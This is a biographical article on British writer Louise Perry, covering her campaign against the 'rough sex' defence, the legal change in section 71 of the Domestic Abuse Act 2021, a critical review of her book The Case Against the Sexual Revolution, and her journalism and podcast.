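# Louise Perry: campaigner, author and podcaster

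## Education, rape crisis work and the campaign against the "rough sex" defence

Louise Perry (born 1992) is a British journalist, author and podcast host who writes about sex, feminism and family life. Her best-known work, the bestselling book *The Case Against the Sexual Revolution* (2022), argues that the sexual freedoms of the 1960s and after have harmed many women more than liberals admit. Since February 2023 she has hosted the podcast *Maiden Mother Matriarch*. Before the book, she worked in a rape crisis centre and then as press officer for We Can't Consent To This, a volunteer group that campaigned against the "rough sex" defence. Defendants who use this defence claim that they killed or injured someone by accident during consensual violent sex.

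### Education and rape crisis work

Perry studied anthropology at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS), part of the University of London. In *The strange world of the radically left-wing Soas university*, an essay for the Spectator, she wrote that she arrived "a wide-eyed lefty". She graduated in 2016, grateful for the teaching but disillusioned with the campus politics.

Profiles disagree about a second degree. The Irish Examiner's *Book Interview* reported that she had finished a degree in Women's Studies at Oxford, while a Law & Liberty review placed both anthropology and women's studies at SOAS. Perry has written about her SOAS degree herself, but the Oxford degree rests on the interviewer's statement, without a quotation from her, and remains unconfirmed. It may still be right, since a postgraduate course after 2016 would fit the dates and she had no particular reason to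 mention it in an essay about SOAS.

She worked at the rape crisis centre both as a student and for some years afterwards. She told the Irish Examiner she was amazed at how far feminist theory was from "the reality of frontline services". *'The Case Against the Sexual Revolution'*, a September 2022 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that at university she had believed hookup culture, pornography and rough sex were acceptable between consenting adults. She had also learnt that rape is about power, not sex. Working at the crisis centre made her doubt that theory of rape, and she then began to rethink other parts of academic feminism. Her views on pornography and rough sex changed over the following decade, so it would be too simple to attribute that change entirely to the job.

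Perry gave the Irish Examiner two reasons for doubting that rape is only about power. She thinks the demographics of victims and perpetrators do not fit the theory, and she asked how anyone could explain men's rape of other men if patriarchy is the dominant motive. A defender of the theory could answer that one man can rape another to dominate or humiliate him. The demographic argument is harder to answer, and she made more of it in her book. Her rape crisis work also strengthened her belief in women-only spaces, which she discussed on The Spectator's *The Louise Perry Edition*.

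Perry accepts consent as a legal standard, but she argues that it is a bare minimum and that people can legally consent to sex that degrades or harms them. In July 2022 she answered questions on the parenting forum Mumsnet, in the thread *AMA with Louise Perry, author of 'The Case Against the Sexual Revolution'* (JuliaMumsnet, 2022). She wrote that the current legal definition of rape is "fine", or at least that she could see no workable alternative.

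Perry said on the Independent Women's Forum podcast *Louise Perry on the consequences of the sexual revolution* (2022) that she began in the radical feminist camp. Radical feminists generally hold that masculinity and femininity are oppressive products of upbringing. She now thinks that some average differences in personality and behaviour between men and women are innate. She mainly criticises what she calls liberal feminism, by which she means feminism that puts women's freedom of choice first and judges sex mainly by whether the adults involved consented. In John Anderson's *Conversations Louise Perry*, she described it as an ideology that treats freedom as the sole goal rather than one good to balance against others. That is a critic's definition, and many feminists who care about consent would say they care about other things too. Commentators often place Perry in reactionary feminism,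 a current that starts from biological differences between the sexes and doubts that modern freedoms have served women.

### We Can't Consent To This

Fiona Mackenzie, not Perry, founded the campaign. In a statement for the Centre for Women's Justice (2019), a legal charity, Mackenzie said she set it up in December 2018, after a judge gave a man a short sentence for the manslaughter of his partner, Natalie Connolly. Perry was the group's press officer by late 2021, when she appeared on The Sacred's *Louise Perry on motherhood, consent and the case against the sexual revolution*. The Cliveden Literary Festival's *Louise Perry* (2022) still gave her that title in July. A later profile, the Centre for Independent Studies' *Louise Perry*, describes the role in the past tense. Some online biographies describe the group as a charity that Perry co-runs, but its own *Get support* page calls it a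 volunteer campaign group.

Perry told the Irish Examiner that the campaign's "tiny group of women, unpaid" had won favourable coverage in both the Guardian and the Daily Mail, and support from both Labour and the Conservatives. She took this as a sign that many people shared a worry nobody was quite putting into words, and it played a large part in her decision to write the book.

Mackenzie had repeatedly noticed the phrase "sex game gone wrong" in reports of murder trials. On Christmas Eve 2018, according to the South West Londoner, she asked Mumsnet users to help her list cases in which a defendant had cited rough sex. She received many examples, some from the 1970s, and seven volunteers joined her.

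By February 2019 their search had found 48 women in the UK who had died in such cases. By December 2019 they had counted 59 deaths since 1972, 20 of them in the previous five years. In a June 2020 guest post on Mumsnet, *There have been 60 other UK women killed in violence*, Mackenzie counted 60 women besides Connolly, including 13 killed since Connolly's death. Fanghanel (2025), in *Queerying Consent*, cites the campaign's total of 62 cases that have come to court since 1972. Mackenzie also told CNN in 2020 that the group had a list of around 250 women in various countries.

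Volunteers working from news reports and tips from the public can show that a kind of case exists and recurs, but they can measure trends less reliably. Articles collected on the campaign's press page, *Press or media request?*, report a tenfold increase in uses of the defence between 1996 and 2016. Court reports from 2016 are far easier to find online than those from 1996, which may explain some of that increase. The recent numbers are still striking, with about four deaths a year in the five years to December 2019, compared with fewer than one a year before that.

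Campaigners also often quoted the group's count that in 45% of the homicides, the man faced a lesser charge than murder or the case ended in some other lenient way, sometimes with no charge at all. We cannot tell from this figure how often the claim about sex caused the result, because it comes with no data on how often men who kill women in other circumstances also escape a murder conviction.

Mackenzie and her colleagues tied these deaths to a wider change in sexual behaviour, which they blamed largely on pornography. Their best evidence of the behaviour was a survey that the BBC published in November 2019. More than a third of the women surveyed, aged between 18 and 39, had experienced unwanted slapping, choking, gagging or spitting during otherwise consensual sex. Mackenzie told BBC Scotland that many of the women who wrote to her were in their forties and fifties and had been appalled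 by what they encountered when they returned to dating. The survey supports the claim that unwanted violence during sex is common among younger women, but it cannot establish that pornography is the cause or that such violence leads to more killings.

### How the claim works in a homicide case

A defendant who claims that a death resulted from "rough sex" is disputing intent. For a murder conviction in English law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended either to kill or to cause really serious harm. The law contains no defence called "rough sex", and nobody can consent to their own death.

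A man who relies on the claim usually admits that he caused the death, but says that the woman wanted the violence as part of sex, that he was trying to please her, and that he never meant to do her serious injury. The only other witness is dead, and as Mackenzie told the Independent, "when they're dead the man gets to tell the story." If the jurors think his account might be true, they cannot be sure of his intent and must acquit him of murder. That leaves manslaughter, which does not require an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, while for manslaughter the judge can choose a term of a few years. Prosecutors know this before the trial and may settle for the lesser charge.

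That is roughly what happened in the Connolly case. Natalie Connolly, who was 26, bled to death in December 2016 with more than 40 injuries. Her partner, John Broadhurst, went on trial for murder at Birmingham Crown Court in November 2018. He said that she had consented to rough sex, and that he later found her at the bottom of the stairs, left her there and went to bed. Partway through the trial, the prosecution changed the charge to manslaughter by gross negligence to have a "realistic prospect of conviction". This offence covers deaths caused by a very serious breach of a duty of care. Broadhurst pleaded guilty, so the jury never had to decide what he had intended by the violence, and his conviction rested on his failure to get help. The judge sentenced him to three years and eight months. The Court of Appeal refused to shorten the sentence in November 2019, and he left prison after 22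 months.

Jurors are not the only people whom the claim can persuade. In We Can't Consent To This' *Written evidence from We Can't Consent To This (DVB0036)*, which the group sent to a parliamentary committee in February 2019, it described four points at which officials accept the story:

- Police treat a death as accidental asphyxiation and do not investigate it as suspicious. The group's example was Lesley Potter, whose husband had in fact murdered her.
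- Coroners find nothing suspicious despite signs of a violent assault.
- The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, decides that a murder charge is unlikely to succeed.
- Judges accept at sentencing that the victim agreed to the violence and that the man did not intend the harm.

Juries sometimes reject the claim. *Telling the wrong stories*, an academic paper on rough sex and coercion, discusses Connolly's case alongside that of Grace Millane, a British backpacker strangled in New Zealand. Her killer also said that consensual sex had gone too far, but a jury convicted him of murder in November 2019.

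### R v Brown and section 71

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had already ruled in R v Brown (1993) that consent is no defence once an act causes actual bodily harm (injury that is more than trifling) or worse. It upheld the convictions of a group of men for sadomasochistic acts carried out in private with willing partners. Brown had stood for 25 years when Broadhurst came to trial, but the courts still accepted that Connolly had consented to beatings with his hand and a boot.

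Mackenzie's group wanted Parliament to settle the matter. Labour's Harriet Harman and the Conservative Mark Garnier, who was Connolly's MP, took up the cause, and in December 2019 the leaders of the three main parties backed a change in the law. The first drafts went further than the final text. In *Consent and the 'Rough Sex' Defence in Rape, Murder, Manslaughter*, Edwards quotes a clause before the bill committee in June 2020 under the heading "No defence for consent to death". MPs approved the government's version on 6 July 2020, and it became law on 29 April 2021.

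Under section 71 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, a defendant who inflicts serious harm cannot argue in defence that the victim consented to it "for the purposes of obtaining sexual gratification". The section applies to three offences from an 1861 statute: assault causing actual bodily harm, wounding or inflicting grievous bodily harm, and the same with intent. Albion Chambers' *New offences of non fatal strangulation* notes that "serious harm" here starts at actual bodily harm, and that the only exception is where the victim knowingly accepted the risk of a sexually transmitted infection. The section does not list murder or manslaughter, but it can still affect a manslaughter case that depends on an unlawful assault, because the defendant can no longer argue that consent made the assault lawful.

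Lawyers soon pointed out that little of this was new. The section "largely codifies previous case law", according to *Rejecting The 'Rough Sex' Defence*, an article on the BJCL law-journal blog. Osborne, in *s71 DAA 2021 Game Changer or Status Quo*, asked whether Parliament had simply satisfied campaign groups while leaving the law as it was. Ministers did not really dispute the first point, since they presented the section as a clarification. The more serious difficulty is intent. Section 71 stops a man from arguing that the woman's consent made his actions lawful, but he can still argue that he never meant to hurt her badly, which is the argument that reduces murder to manslaughter.

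The case for restating Brown is that people who were supposed to apply it did not. Solicitors Journal's *Safe as houses?* (2021) wrote of a "collective amnesia by the courts" about the ruling. A CPS letter reported by the Sunday Times in May 2020 is stronger evidence. In it, a prosecutor who had refused to charge a man with assault told the woman that the courts had shown an interest in changing the law, so the man might be able to say she had consented. If prosecutors were that unsure of Brown, there was some need for a plain statute, particularly in assault cases where the victim is alive. Perry told the Irish Examiner, "We succeeded in changing the law as we wanted to."

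The opposite objection is that the law punishes too much. The men in Brown had willing partners, and some scholars of sexuality, including Fanghanel, treat consent as what separates rough sex from assault. Perry would answer that consent alone does not make serious injury acceptable. Academic opinion is divided even within one collection on the defence, introduced by Bows and Herring, which contains a chapter by Mackenzie and another by Emily Bradley on the "unexpected toll" of section 71.

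### Strangulation and sentencing since 2021

A case from Darlington soon showed a weakness in section 71. Sam Pybus strangled Sophie Moss, a mother of two, during sex in February 2021. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter and in September was sentenced to four years and eight months. The killing came before section 71 took effect, so the case is not a clean test of the new law, but the section does not prevent a guilty plea to manslaughter. The attorney general referred the sentence to the Court of Appeal as too lenient, and We Can't Consent To This and the Centre for Women's Justice applied to intervene. In November 2021 the judges declined to increase the sentence.

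In *Perverts to get more time in jail for 'rough sex' killings*, written in February 2024, We Can't Consent To This acknowledged that men could still persuade a judge at sentencing that the violence was consensual, even though the 2021 Act had made clear that nobody can consent to serious harm. The group noted that Clare Wade KC, who reviewed sentencing in domestic homicides for the government, had raised the same problem. It was responding to an announcement by Alex Chalk, then justice secretary, that he intended to lengthen sentences for men who kill through abusive, degrading or dangerous sexual violence. Mackenzie called the announcement "an important step", although the law had not yet changed.

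The 2021 Act made a firmer change on strangulation, which can be very dangerous but leave few marks, so prosecutors had struggled to prove a serious assault. A separate section made non-fatal strangulation an offence in its own right from 7 June 2022. According to Guildhall Chambers' *Non fatal strangulation* (2023), the offence covers intentional strangling and any other battery that affects the victim's ability to breathe. An adult in England can still lawfully consent to strangulation during sex, but consent is no defence if the victim suffers serious harm that the accused intended or recklessly risked. Northern Ireland adopted both measures in 2022, and the official notes to the *Justice (Sexual Offences and Trafficking Victims) Act (Northern Ireland) 2022* (2022) likewise describe the consent rule as clarifying the existing common law.

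## The Case Against the Sexual Revolution (2022)

Polity published Perry's first book in Britain in June 2022 and in the United States that August. It is about 200 pages long and has a foreword by Kathleen Stock, a philosopher known for her gender-critical views on trans rights. Perry barely discusses trans rights in the book. On JuliaMumsnet's thread, she said other writers had covered the subject and she took their conclusions as given.

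Perry's argument starts with the contraceptive pill, which let women have sex without much fear of pregnancy. This removed an old reason for restraint, and a culture of casual sex took hold. On average men want casual sex more than women do, so this culture suits more men than women. Many women go along with it anyway, so Perry thinks a woman's consent does not prove that an act does her no harm. She concludes that norms of restraint, and marriage in particular, would protect women better.

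### The Pill and the playboy

Sexual norms had loosened before, as in the late Roman Empire, Georgian Britain and 1920s America. Perry argues that poor contraception limited those earlier changes. A man who wanted sex outside marriage mostly had to pay for it or find one of the few women willing to risk disgrace. The change of the 1960s lasted because women could control their own fertility with the Pill, the diaphragm and later the intrauterine device. In *Has the sexual revolution backfired?*, Perry also credits washing machines, central heating and other domestic goods, which made it easier for women to live as men did.

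Perry calls the Pill a good and necessary invention. But fear of pregnancy had been one of the last reasons a woman could give for refusing sex, and Perry argues that men like Hugh Hefner, the founder of *Playboy*, had every reason to want that fear gone. Her opening chapter compares Hefner with Marilyn Monroe, the magazine's first centrefold in 1953. Monroe had posed four years earlier for $50, because she badly needed money, and signed the release under a false name. Hefner printed the pictures without asking or paying her. She died young, while he lived to 91 and was buried next to her in a crypt he had bought for $75,000. Two famous lives prove little about men and women in general, but the signed release is more telling because it records Monroe's agreement and not how she felt about it.

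Spiked's *The reactionary turn against the sexual revolution* (2023) objected that the Pill gave women far more than casual sex. Without the worry of pregnancy, they could imagine a future in the office, the lecture theatre and the recording studio. The magazine accused Perry and her fellow writer Mary Harrington of wanting to return to the past. Perry denies this and thinks a return to the 1950s is neither possible nor desirable. She told The Christian Science Monitor that women had been "slaves to their reproductive systems" and that freeing them was "unambiguously a good thing", though it came with trade-offs. The main disagreement is over how the harms compare with the gains. A woman who owes her degree and career to the Pill may think these were worth some unhappy affairs, and Perry has no common measure of the two that would prove her wrong.

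### Sexual disenchantment

Contraception made casual sex safer, but people also had to come to believe that it did not matter much. Perry calls this belief sexual disenchantment. On this view, sex is a leisure activity with only the meaning its participants give it, so people can buy and sell it like anything else. RealClearReligion's *Re-enchanting Celibacy* (2024) traces the idea to an essay by Aaron Sibarium about *Cuties*, a Netflix release. The word "disenchantment" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for the loss of magic in the natural world as rational explanation spread.

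Richard Beck (2022), who quotes the passage on his blog *Experimental Theology*, noted that Perry blames liberalism for disenchantment, while writers usually blame science and reason. She argues that someone who wants to be completely free must attack whatever restricts them, and the belief that sex is special restricts people a good deal.

Perry thinks that people profess this idea without living by it. Her best evidence, as summarized by Publishers Weekly (2022), is that feminists who say "sex work is work" are also very sensitive to sexual impropriety in their own offices. If sex were a service like any other, a manager who asked an employee for it would be doing something like asking her to work late, but almost nobody sees it that way.

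A liberal could reply that there is no contradiction, because in Sibarium's definition sex has whatever value consenting adults assign to it, and the employee is free to assign it a very high one. That makes the position consistent, but it doesn't explain why so many people who call sex "no big deal" react to the manager in the same way. Perry also says that people who hold firmly to disenchantment generally make themselves miserable. That claim is much harder to judge, since unhappy people may be more likely to talk about it.

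### The sociosexuality gap

Sociosexuality is a measure of a person's interest in sexual variety and willingness to have sex without commitment. It differs from sex drive, because someone can want a great deal of sex with only one partner. Perry attributes the difference in sociosexuality between men and women to evolution. Before the Pill, sex could lead to nine months of pregnancy, a dangerous labour and years of infant care for a woman, while a man could father a child with far less risk and effort. Natural selection therefore favoured women who chose carefully.

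Kay Hymowitz's favourable review in City Journal, *Revolutionary Discontents*, begins with the best-known experiment on the subject, which the psychologists Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield ran at Florida State University in 1978. Young men and women working for them approached students of the opposite sex, told them they found them attractive and asked one of three questions. They approached 48 men and 48 women, 16 of each sex for each question.

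| Question | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would you go out with me tonight? | 56% | 50% |
| Would you come to my apartment tonight? | 6% | 69% |
| Would you go to bed with me tonight? | 0% | 75% |

More than half the women accepted a date, so they were not simply put off by a stranger's approach. The percentages are rough because each is based on only 16 people, but a second round in 1982 gave very similar results. However, the experiment cannot separate lack of interest from fear. Some feminists argued that women would be as keen as men if they did not have to worry about assault.

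Hymowitz credits Perry with showing that both explanations can be true. Men want casual sex more, and they are also much stronger. Perry says that men can punch with about twice the force of women on average, which makes going home with a stranger risky for a woman even if she cannot get pregnant. Perry also notes that gay men and lesbians differ in the same direction. This supports her case because a lesbian meeting another woman has little reason to fear male violence.

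An average difference still leaves a lot of overlap. David Schmitt's survey of about 14,000 people in 48 countries, published in 2005, put men's average sociosexuality about three-quarters of a standard deviation above women's. If the scores of both sexes form bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 70% of the time, and nearly a quarter of women would score above the average man. So nobody can tell what a particular woman wants just from her sex. Perry's argument depends only on the difference among millions of people, where the same gap leaves many more men than women looking for casual sex.

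Several reviewers thought Perry relied too heavily on biology. Gaby Hinsliff (2022), in the New Statesman, cited the psychologist Cordelia Fine's work on disentangling biology from social conditioning. Publishers Weekly called Perry's perspective "essentialist". Susie Goldsbrough suggested in the Times that women may dislike casual sex because of old norms built around pregnancy, or because they get less pleasure from it than men do.

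Perry replied to similar doubts on Mumsnet, writing that "average" was the crucial word and that there were plenty of outliers. She also understood why feminists were wary, since men had long used supposed facts about women's brains to keep them out of public life. Even so, she said on JuliaMumsnet's thread, "we don't have a choice about acknowledging biologically-rooted difference."

If women now enjoy casual sex less than men do, a culture that pushes them into it is bad for them, whether genes or upbringing explain the difference. Much of Perry's case would therefore hold even if she were wrong about the cause. The cause matters more for the remedy, because if upbringing explains most of the gap, feminists could try to close it, though Perry thinks they would fail.

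Her most contentious use of biology is her argument that rape has a biological component. She contrasts Susan Brownmiller's *Against Our Will*, which treats rape as an instrument of male power, with *A Natural History of Rape*, which looks for an evolutionary explanation. When a Mumsnet reader asked how this could account for mass rape in wartime, Perry answered that the lawlessness of war gives would-be rapists more opportunities. Her answer makes wartime rape compatible with the evolutionary view, but a theory based on power predicts it just as well.

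### Who gains from casual sex

If more men than women want casual sex, some men will go without unless women change their behaviour. In a passage from the book that Perry posted on Mumsnet, she says that before reliable contraception, most societies expected most women to have sex only within marriage, while a minority of poor women met the remaining male demand as prostitutes. Today, she says, the solution is to encourage women of every class to meet it. She calls this having "sex like a man", a phrase from the first episode of *Sex and the City*.

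Perry compares the result to an unregulated market. She quotes the socialist historian R. H. Tawney, who was writing about economic freedom: "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows." On dating apps, she says, women cluster towards the richest and most handsome men, who can see a different woman every day. Those men do well, as do the smaller number of women who really want variety. Other women feel they must join in or seem frigid. Perry argues that unwanted sex is worse than sexual frustration, so feminists should ask men to behave more like women.

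The novelist Kat Rosenfield (2022), writing in UnHerd, found the evolutionary chapters the most compelling and agreed that the freedom to have sex like a man had not benefited women. She objected that Perry sees women only as suppliers of sex and never considers what they might want. When women say they enjoy rough sex, Perry attributes it to "more or less subtle coercion". Perry acknowledges the huge female readership of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, a novel about bondage and submission, and finds it troubling, but Rosenfield thought it showed what many women like.

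Perry concedes that casual sex is fine for some women. She told The Christian Science Monitor that her critics tend to be younger women and her admirers middle-aged or older, often with teenage children. She thinks the older women once shared the younger ones' views and changed their minds through experience. That may be so, but the explanation lets her discount almost any young woman who disagrees with her. A study that followed the same women for twenty years would be better evidence than letters from readers.

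### Consent and the case against pornography

Perry gives a psychological reason why women might agree to things that hurt them. Women score higher than men on average for agreeableness, which she says most people would call niceness. She thinks this makes it easy to persuade them, especially young women, to put their own interests second in bed. She complains that liberal feminism makes this worse by teaching women to distrust moral intuition, the gut feeling that something is wrong even when everyone involved has agreed to it.

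Pornography is her main example of consent concealing harm. Once a performer signs a form, the producer, the website's operator and the viewer can all say that she agreed. Perry writes that female performers are far more likely than their peers to have been in foster care or suffered sexual abuse as children, and to have experienced domestic violence as adults. A woman with that history and few other ways to earn money can give legally valid consent and still come to harm.

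Perry describes how sites owned by MindGeek, then the parent company of Pornhub, hosted videos of real sexual abuse. A film of a rape may look much like a film of two actors, so even a viewer who cares about consent cannot reliably tell whether there was any.

She then turns to the viewers, who have also chosen what they do. She borrows the historian David Courtwright's term "limbic capitalism" for industries that profit from basic impulses and encourage compulsive use. Many pornography viewers have mixed feelings about it but keep watching. In *The sex recession*, Perry (2021) had already described men who could no longer enjoy sex with another person after too much masturbation, sometimes with heavy use of pornography. She proposed that the whole culture was suffering from something similar, and the book has a passage headed "Cultural death grip syndrome".

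The last harm falls on people who may never watch pornography. Hinsliff thought some of Perry's most powerful pages were on strangulation, which has spread from extreme pornography into ordinary sex even though fetish clubs ban it as too dangerous. The Week, summarising the reviews, reported that the book makes a "cast-iron link" between pornography and "rough sex" defences in murder cases. That claim is too strong, because the survey evidence behind the campaign could not show that pornography was the cause. A high rate of childhood abuse among performers also does not establish whether a particular performer consented freely. Perry's argument about the abuse videos is stronger, because the harm there does not depend on how pornography affects its viewers.

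The chapter ends with advice to stop watching pornography. Hinsliff asked how that would help a woman whose partners are "steeped in it". Perry's proposals on JuliaMumsnet's thread answer Hinsliff better than the chapter does. Perry said there that she had left government policy out of the book but had plenty of ideas. She wanted executives of pornography platforms to face personal criminal liability when they break existing law, along with large fines, and she favoured strict smartphone bans in schools where pupils use pornography to intimidate girls.

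### Advice to young women

The conclusion, "Listen to Your Mother", gives direct advice. Perry tells young women to:

- distrust any ideology that asks them to ignore their moral intuition
- keep away from men who are aroused by violence, whatever vocabulary those men use for it
- avoid getting drunk except with female friends or men they trust completely
- avoid dating apps and meet men through friends
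- wait a few months before having sex with a new boyfriend
- sleep only with men who would make good fathers, as a test of character even if they do not plan to have children

Critics said that this advice puts the burden of safety on women. Perry agrees that it would be better to tell men not to rape, but argues that "rapists don't care what feminists have to say". She has little faith in consent workshops for the same reason, and would rather give dangerous men fewer opportunities. Her advice does not make a victim responsible for what a rapist does, but it does restrict women's freedom somewhat, and Perry has to show that they get enough safety in return.

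The advice offers little protection against many rapes. The Week reported that about half of rape victims are or have been in a relationship with their attacker. Staying sober at parties does not protect a woman from being raped by her boyfriend. Waiting a few months might help her notice that a man is violent, but some men hide it for longer.

Hinsliff also asked what a woman should do if she gives up dating apps and her friends know no nice single men. Rosenfield objected more broadly that Perry often treated ordinary disappointment as if it belonged with crime, and doubted that anyone could learn what they want without making some mistakes.

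### The case for marriage

Perry's remedy for male behaviour is monogamous marriage. Lifelong monogamy is unusual across human cultures, but she thinks it tames men, because they have to behave respectably and commit before they can have sex. She also thinks it gives children the best chance of a stable home, and she discourages divorce, particularly for couples with children. She recognises that these are Christian virtues, though in 2022 she defended them "from secular priors". On Mumsnet she noted that early Christianity was radical in the Roman world because it asked men as well as women to be faithful.

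Rachel Cooke, who admired the book, disagreed with Perry about marriage and said unhappy marriages are bad for children. Marriage can also be dangerous for wives, as Lesley Potter's murder by her husband showed. Perry told the Monitor that marriage restrains men "not perfectly by any means", but better than almost anything else. To test that claim, we would need to compare wives with similar women who live with or date men, and the figure for rapes by partners does not separate these groups. Perry's dislike of divorce is more worrying, because where people disapprove of divorce, every wife finds it harder to leave, including one whose husband is violent.

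The American Conservative attacked her from the right, complaining that she would not say procreation was the purpose of marriage because that would exclude same-sex couples. She also blames the welfare state for acting as a "back-up husband" but thinks cutting it would cause misery. In the magazine's view, that left her with only advice to be choosier about men, which was far too little for a problem of this size.

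### Reception and later editions

In the Observer, Cooke called the book urgent and brave, and thought it might prove "one of the most important feminist books of its time". Joan Smith, also favourable, agreed in *What Women Really Want* that a revolution that promised women exciting change had ended up favouring men. In *Why should advocating sexual restraint be ridiculed?*, Rustin (2022) defended Perry against people who mocked her as a new Mary Whitehouse, the campaigner against sex on British television. Publishers Weekly said the book "misses the mark" and was unlikely to persuade young women who had embraced their sexual agency. Elaine Graham-Leigh, reviewing it for the left-wing site Counterfire, thought it raised important questions from deeply flawed premises.

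Perry thanks the radical feminist Julie Bindel for commenting on drafts or proposals, and Bindel's praise appears on the book's jacket. Quillette's *Children of the Counter-Revolution* (2022) noted that Bindel then wrote a very negative review for UnHerd, accusing Perry of "pre-feminist sexual modesty".

Religious and conservative reviewers often wished that Perry had gone further. *Book Review* (2024), in the Reformed Christian publication AP, called the book "A Half-Return to Sanity". In the Institute for Family Studies' *Surviving Sexual Dystopia*, Helen Roy praised the book warmly but wanted more about the violence of abortion. Roy is one of the friends Perry thanks in the acknowledgements, so her praise counts for a little less.

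In March 2025, Perry published a 176-page adaptation for young adults, *A New Guide to Sex in the 21st Century* (Perry, 2025). The Washington Free Beacon's *The Costs and Consequences of Sexual Liberation* welcomed its brief chapters. People were still arguing about the original book in January 2026, when Prospect published an article, "Feminists Against Progress", that attributed a false quotation to it. The magazine withdrew the article a week later and apologised to Perry in *Removed* (2026).

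## Journalism, public debates and the Maiden Mother Matriarch podcast

Perry wrote for newspapers and magazines before her book appeared. Its success brought her columns, invitations to debate and, from February 2023, a podcast. In 2022 she wrote mostly about sex and marriage, but by 2026 she was just as likely to discuss immigration, the decline of Christianity or the future of liberalism.

### Columns and essays

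Profiles of Perry list many outlets but seldom show when or how often she wrote for each. In October 2022 the Independent Women's Forum introduced her as a columnist at the New Statesman and the Daily Mail. An undated profile from the Centre for Independent Studies describes her only as a contributor to the New Statesman whose work also appears in the Spectator and the Mail. In an interview recorded after the podcast began, John Anderson called her a columnist for the British comment site UnHerd. Her author page at The Spectator lists only a few articles, including one on the feminist case for marriage and one on adverts that mock fathers.

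| Outlet | Her role | Dated evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Spectator | Occasional articles | January 2020 and 2022 |
| New Statesman | Regular column | October 2022 |
| Daily Mail | Column, or frequent articles | October 2022 |
| UnHerd | Regular column | Some time after February 2023 |
| First Things | Essay | October 2023 |
| Wall Street Journal | Probably a regular column | January 2026 |
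| New York Times | Guest essay | January 2026 |

The evidence that Perry has a column in the Wall Street Journal comes from her own notes to a January 2026 podcast episode, which link to "My WSJ column" on communism and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. This is not conclusive, because journalists sometimes call a single opinion piece a column. But it is the most recent sign of a regular post, so the Journal is the most likely place for her to have a column in late 2026. The claims about the New Statesman and the Mail are four years old, and biographies that repeat them in the present tense may well be out of date.

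Perry also co-founded a think tank, The Other Half, in 2022. Sullivan introduced it that year in *Louise Perry on the Sexual Revolution* as non-partisan and feminist, with Perry as research director. The Centre for Independent Studies describes its aim as "practical, workable policies" for women and families, but names no report or change in the law resulting from its work. This makes the think tank harder to assess than We Can't Consent To This, which can cite section 71 as a result of its campaigning.

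### Debates in Oxford and Los Angeles

In February 2022, four months before the book came out, Perry spoke at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, against the motion "We Should Welcome the New Era of Porn". She cited evidence of high suicide rates among performers. Those figures do not show whether the work harms performers or attracts people who were already in distress. She also questioned whether young adults in the industry gave informed consent, and urged the audience to avoid internet pornography. The students rejected the motion.

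Bari Weiss, founder of the news site The Free Press, moderated a bigger debate in a Los Angeles theatre on 13 September 2023, on whether the sexual revolution had failed. Perry and the podcaster Anna Khachiyan argued that it had, against the musician Grimes and the writer Sarah Haider. The Free Press took the evening as proof that "debate isn't dead", while a Los Angeles Times headline called it self-promotion. The yes-or-no question did not suit Perry's position well, because she had already said that freeing women from constant pregnancy was good.

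### How the podcast works

*Maiden Mother Matriarch* is named after three stages of a woman's life. Perry began with roughly one long interview a week, and by spring 2024 she was releasing two. By 2026 she had settled on one, usually over an hour long, and a bonus episode of about twenty minutes on the news or a new film.

Perry earns money from the podcast through subscriptions and adverts. Anyone can hear the free version, which in 2024 usually ran for about 45 minutes, and subscribers get an extended conversation. SideStack's *Maiden Mother Matriarch* listed the subscription price in April 2025 as $8 a month or $79 a year. Perry reads the adverts herself, some for 321, an online introduction to Christianity presented by a former guest.

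Play Podcasts listed 259 episodes of *Maiden Mother Matriarch with Louise Perry* on 20 May 2026, including bonus episodes. The numbered interviews had reached 193 by the end of April. Perry released number 174 on 30 November 2025 and number 179 on 5 January 2026, so Transgender Map, a website hostile to the show, is wrong to report that it went on hiatus in November. The podcast was releasing two episodes a week in May 2026, so it is probably still running in December, but no episode dated after May confirms this.

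Her guests have included the historian Tom Holland, the economist Bryan Caplan, the psychologist Paul Bloom and Katharine Birbalsingh, a London headteacher known for strict discipline. Despite her harsh review of the book, Julie Bindel appeared in April 2024 to discuss the feminist arguments of the 1980s over sex and class conflict within feminism. She returned the following year.

Perry sometimes invites two guests who disagree. In October 2025 she asked Ann Furedi and Leah Libresco Sargeant whether access to legal abortion is essential to women's flourishing. Furedi used to run Britain's largest abortion provider and has written a book making the moral case for abortion. Sargeant works on family policy in Washington and wrote *The Dignity of Dependence*. Perry released the whole debate for free.

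A month later the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman debated eugenics with Lyman Stone, a demographer who wants higher birth rates. Fleischman argued that most people already accept some eugenic policies, and that governments should encourage sterilisation or long-term contraception among groups such as drug addicts.

A March 2026 interview with Anthony Daniels, who writes as Theodore Dalrymple, was closer to Perry's own concerns. Daniels worked as a doctor in a prison and an inner-city hospital, where he interviewed about 10,000 people who had attempted suicide. He and Perry discussed domestic abuse, poverty and the effects of the sexual revolution on the poorest people in Britain. Daniels's interviews were numerous, but people who have attempted suicide are not typical even of the very poor.

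### From sexual politics to British politics

The earliest episodes stayed close to the book. According to MyPodcastData's *Maiden Mother Matriarch with Louise Perry*, Perry and Fleischman talked about affairs, polyamory and the dating market in March 2023. The nine episodes of July 2024 were still mostly about love, attraction, marriage and the mind. Only one was mainly about party politics, an interview with the Cambridge philosopher James Orr about conservatism and the Conservative Party's coming defeat.

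March 2026 also had nine episodes, which Play Podcasts lists with descriptions. Six were mainly about immigration or the state of Britain, including a discussion of a by-election and an interview with the novelist Lionel Shriver about her story of an asylum seeker in Brooklyn. Another was about paganism. Two months is a small sample, and in April Perry returned to evolutionary psychology and the "manosphere", the online world of male grievance and dating advice. The show's Acast page still describes it as "a podcast about sexual politics".

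Perry had focused on sexual violence since her time at the rape crisis centre, and that subject led her to some of her newer ones. In a January 2025 episode listed by Audible, she and the journalist Poppy Coburn discussed Rotherham, a town in northern England where gangs of men sexually exploited girls for years while the authorities failed to stop them. The scandal also involved class, policing and immigration, and Perry went on to make episodes about all three.

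### "We Are Repaganizing"

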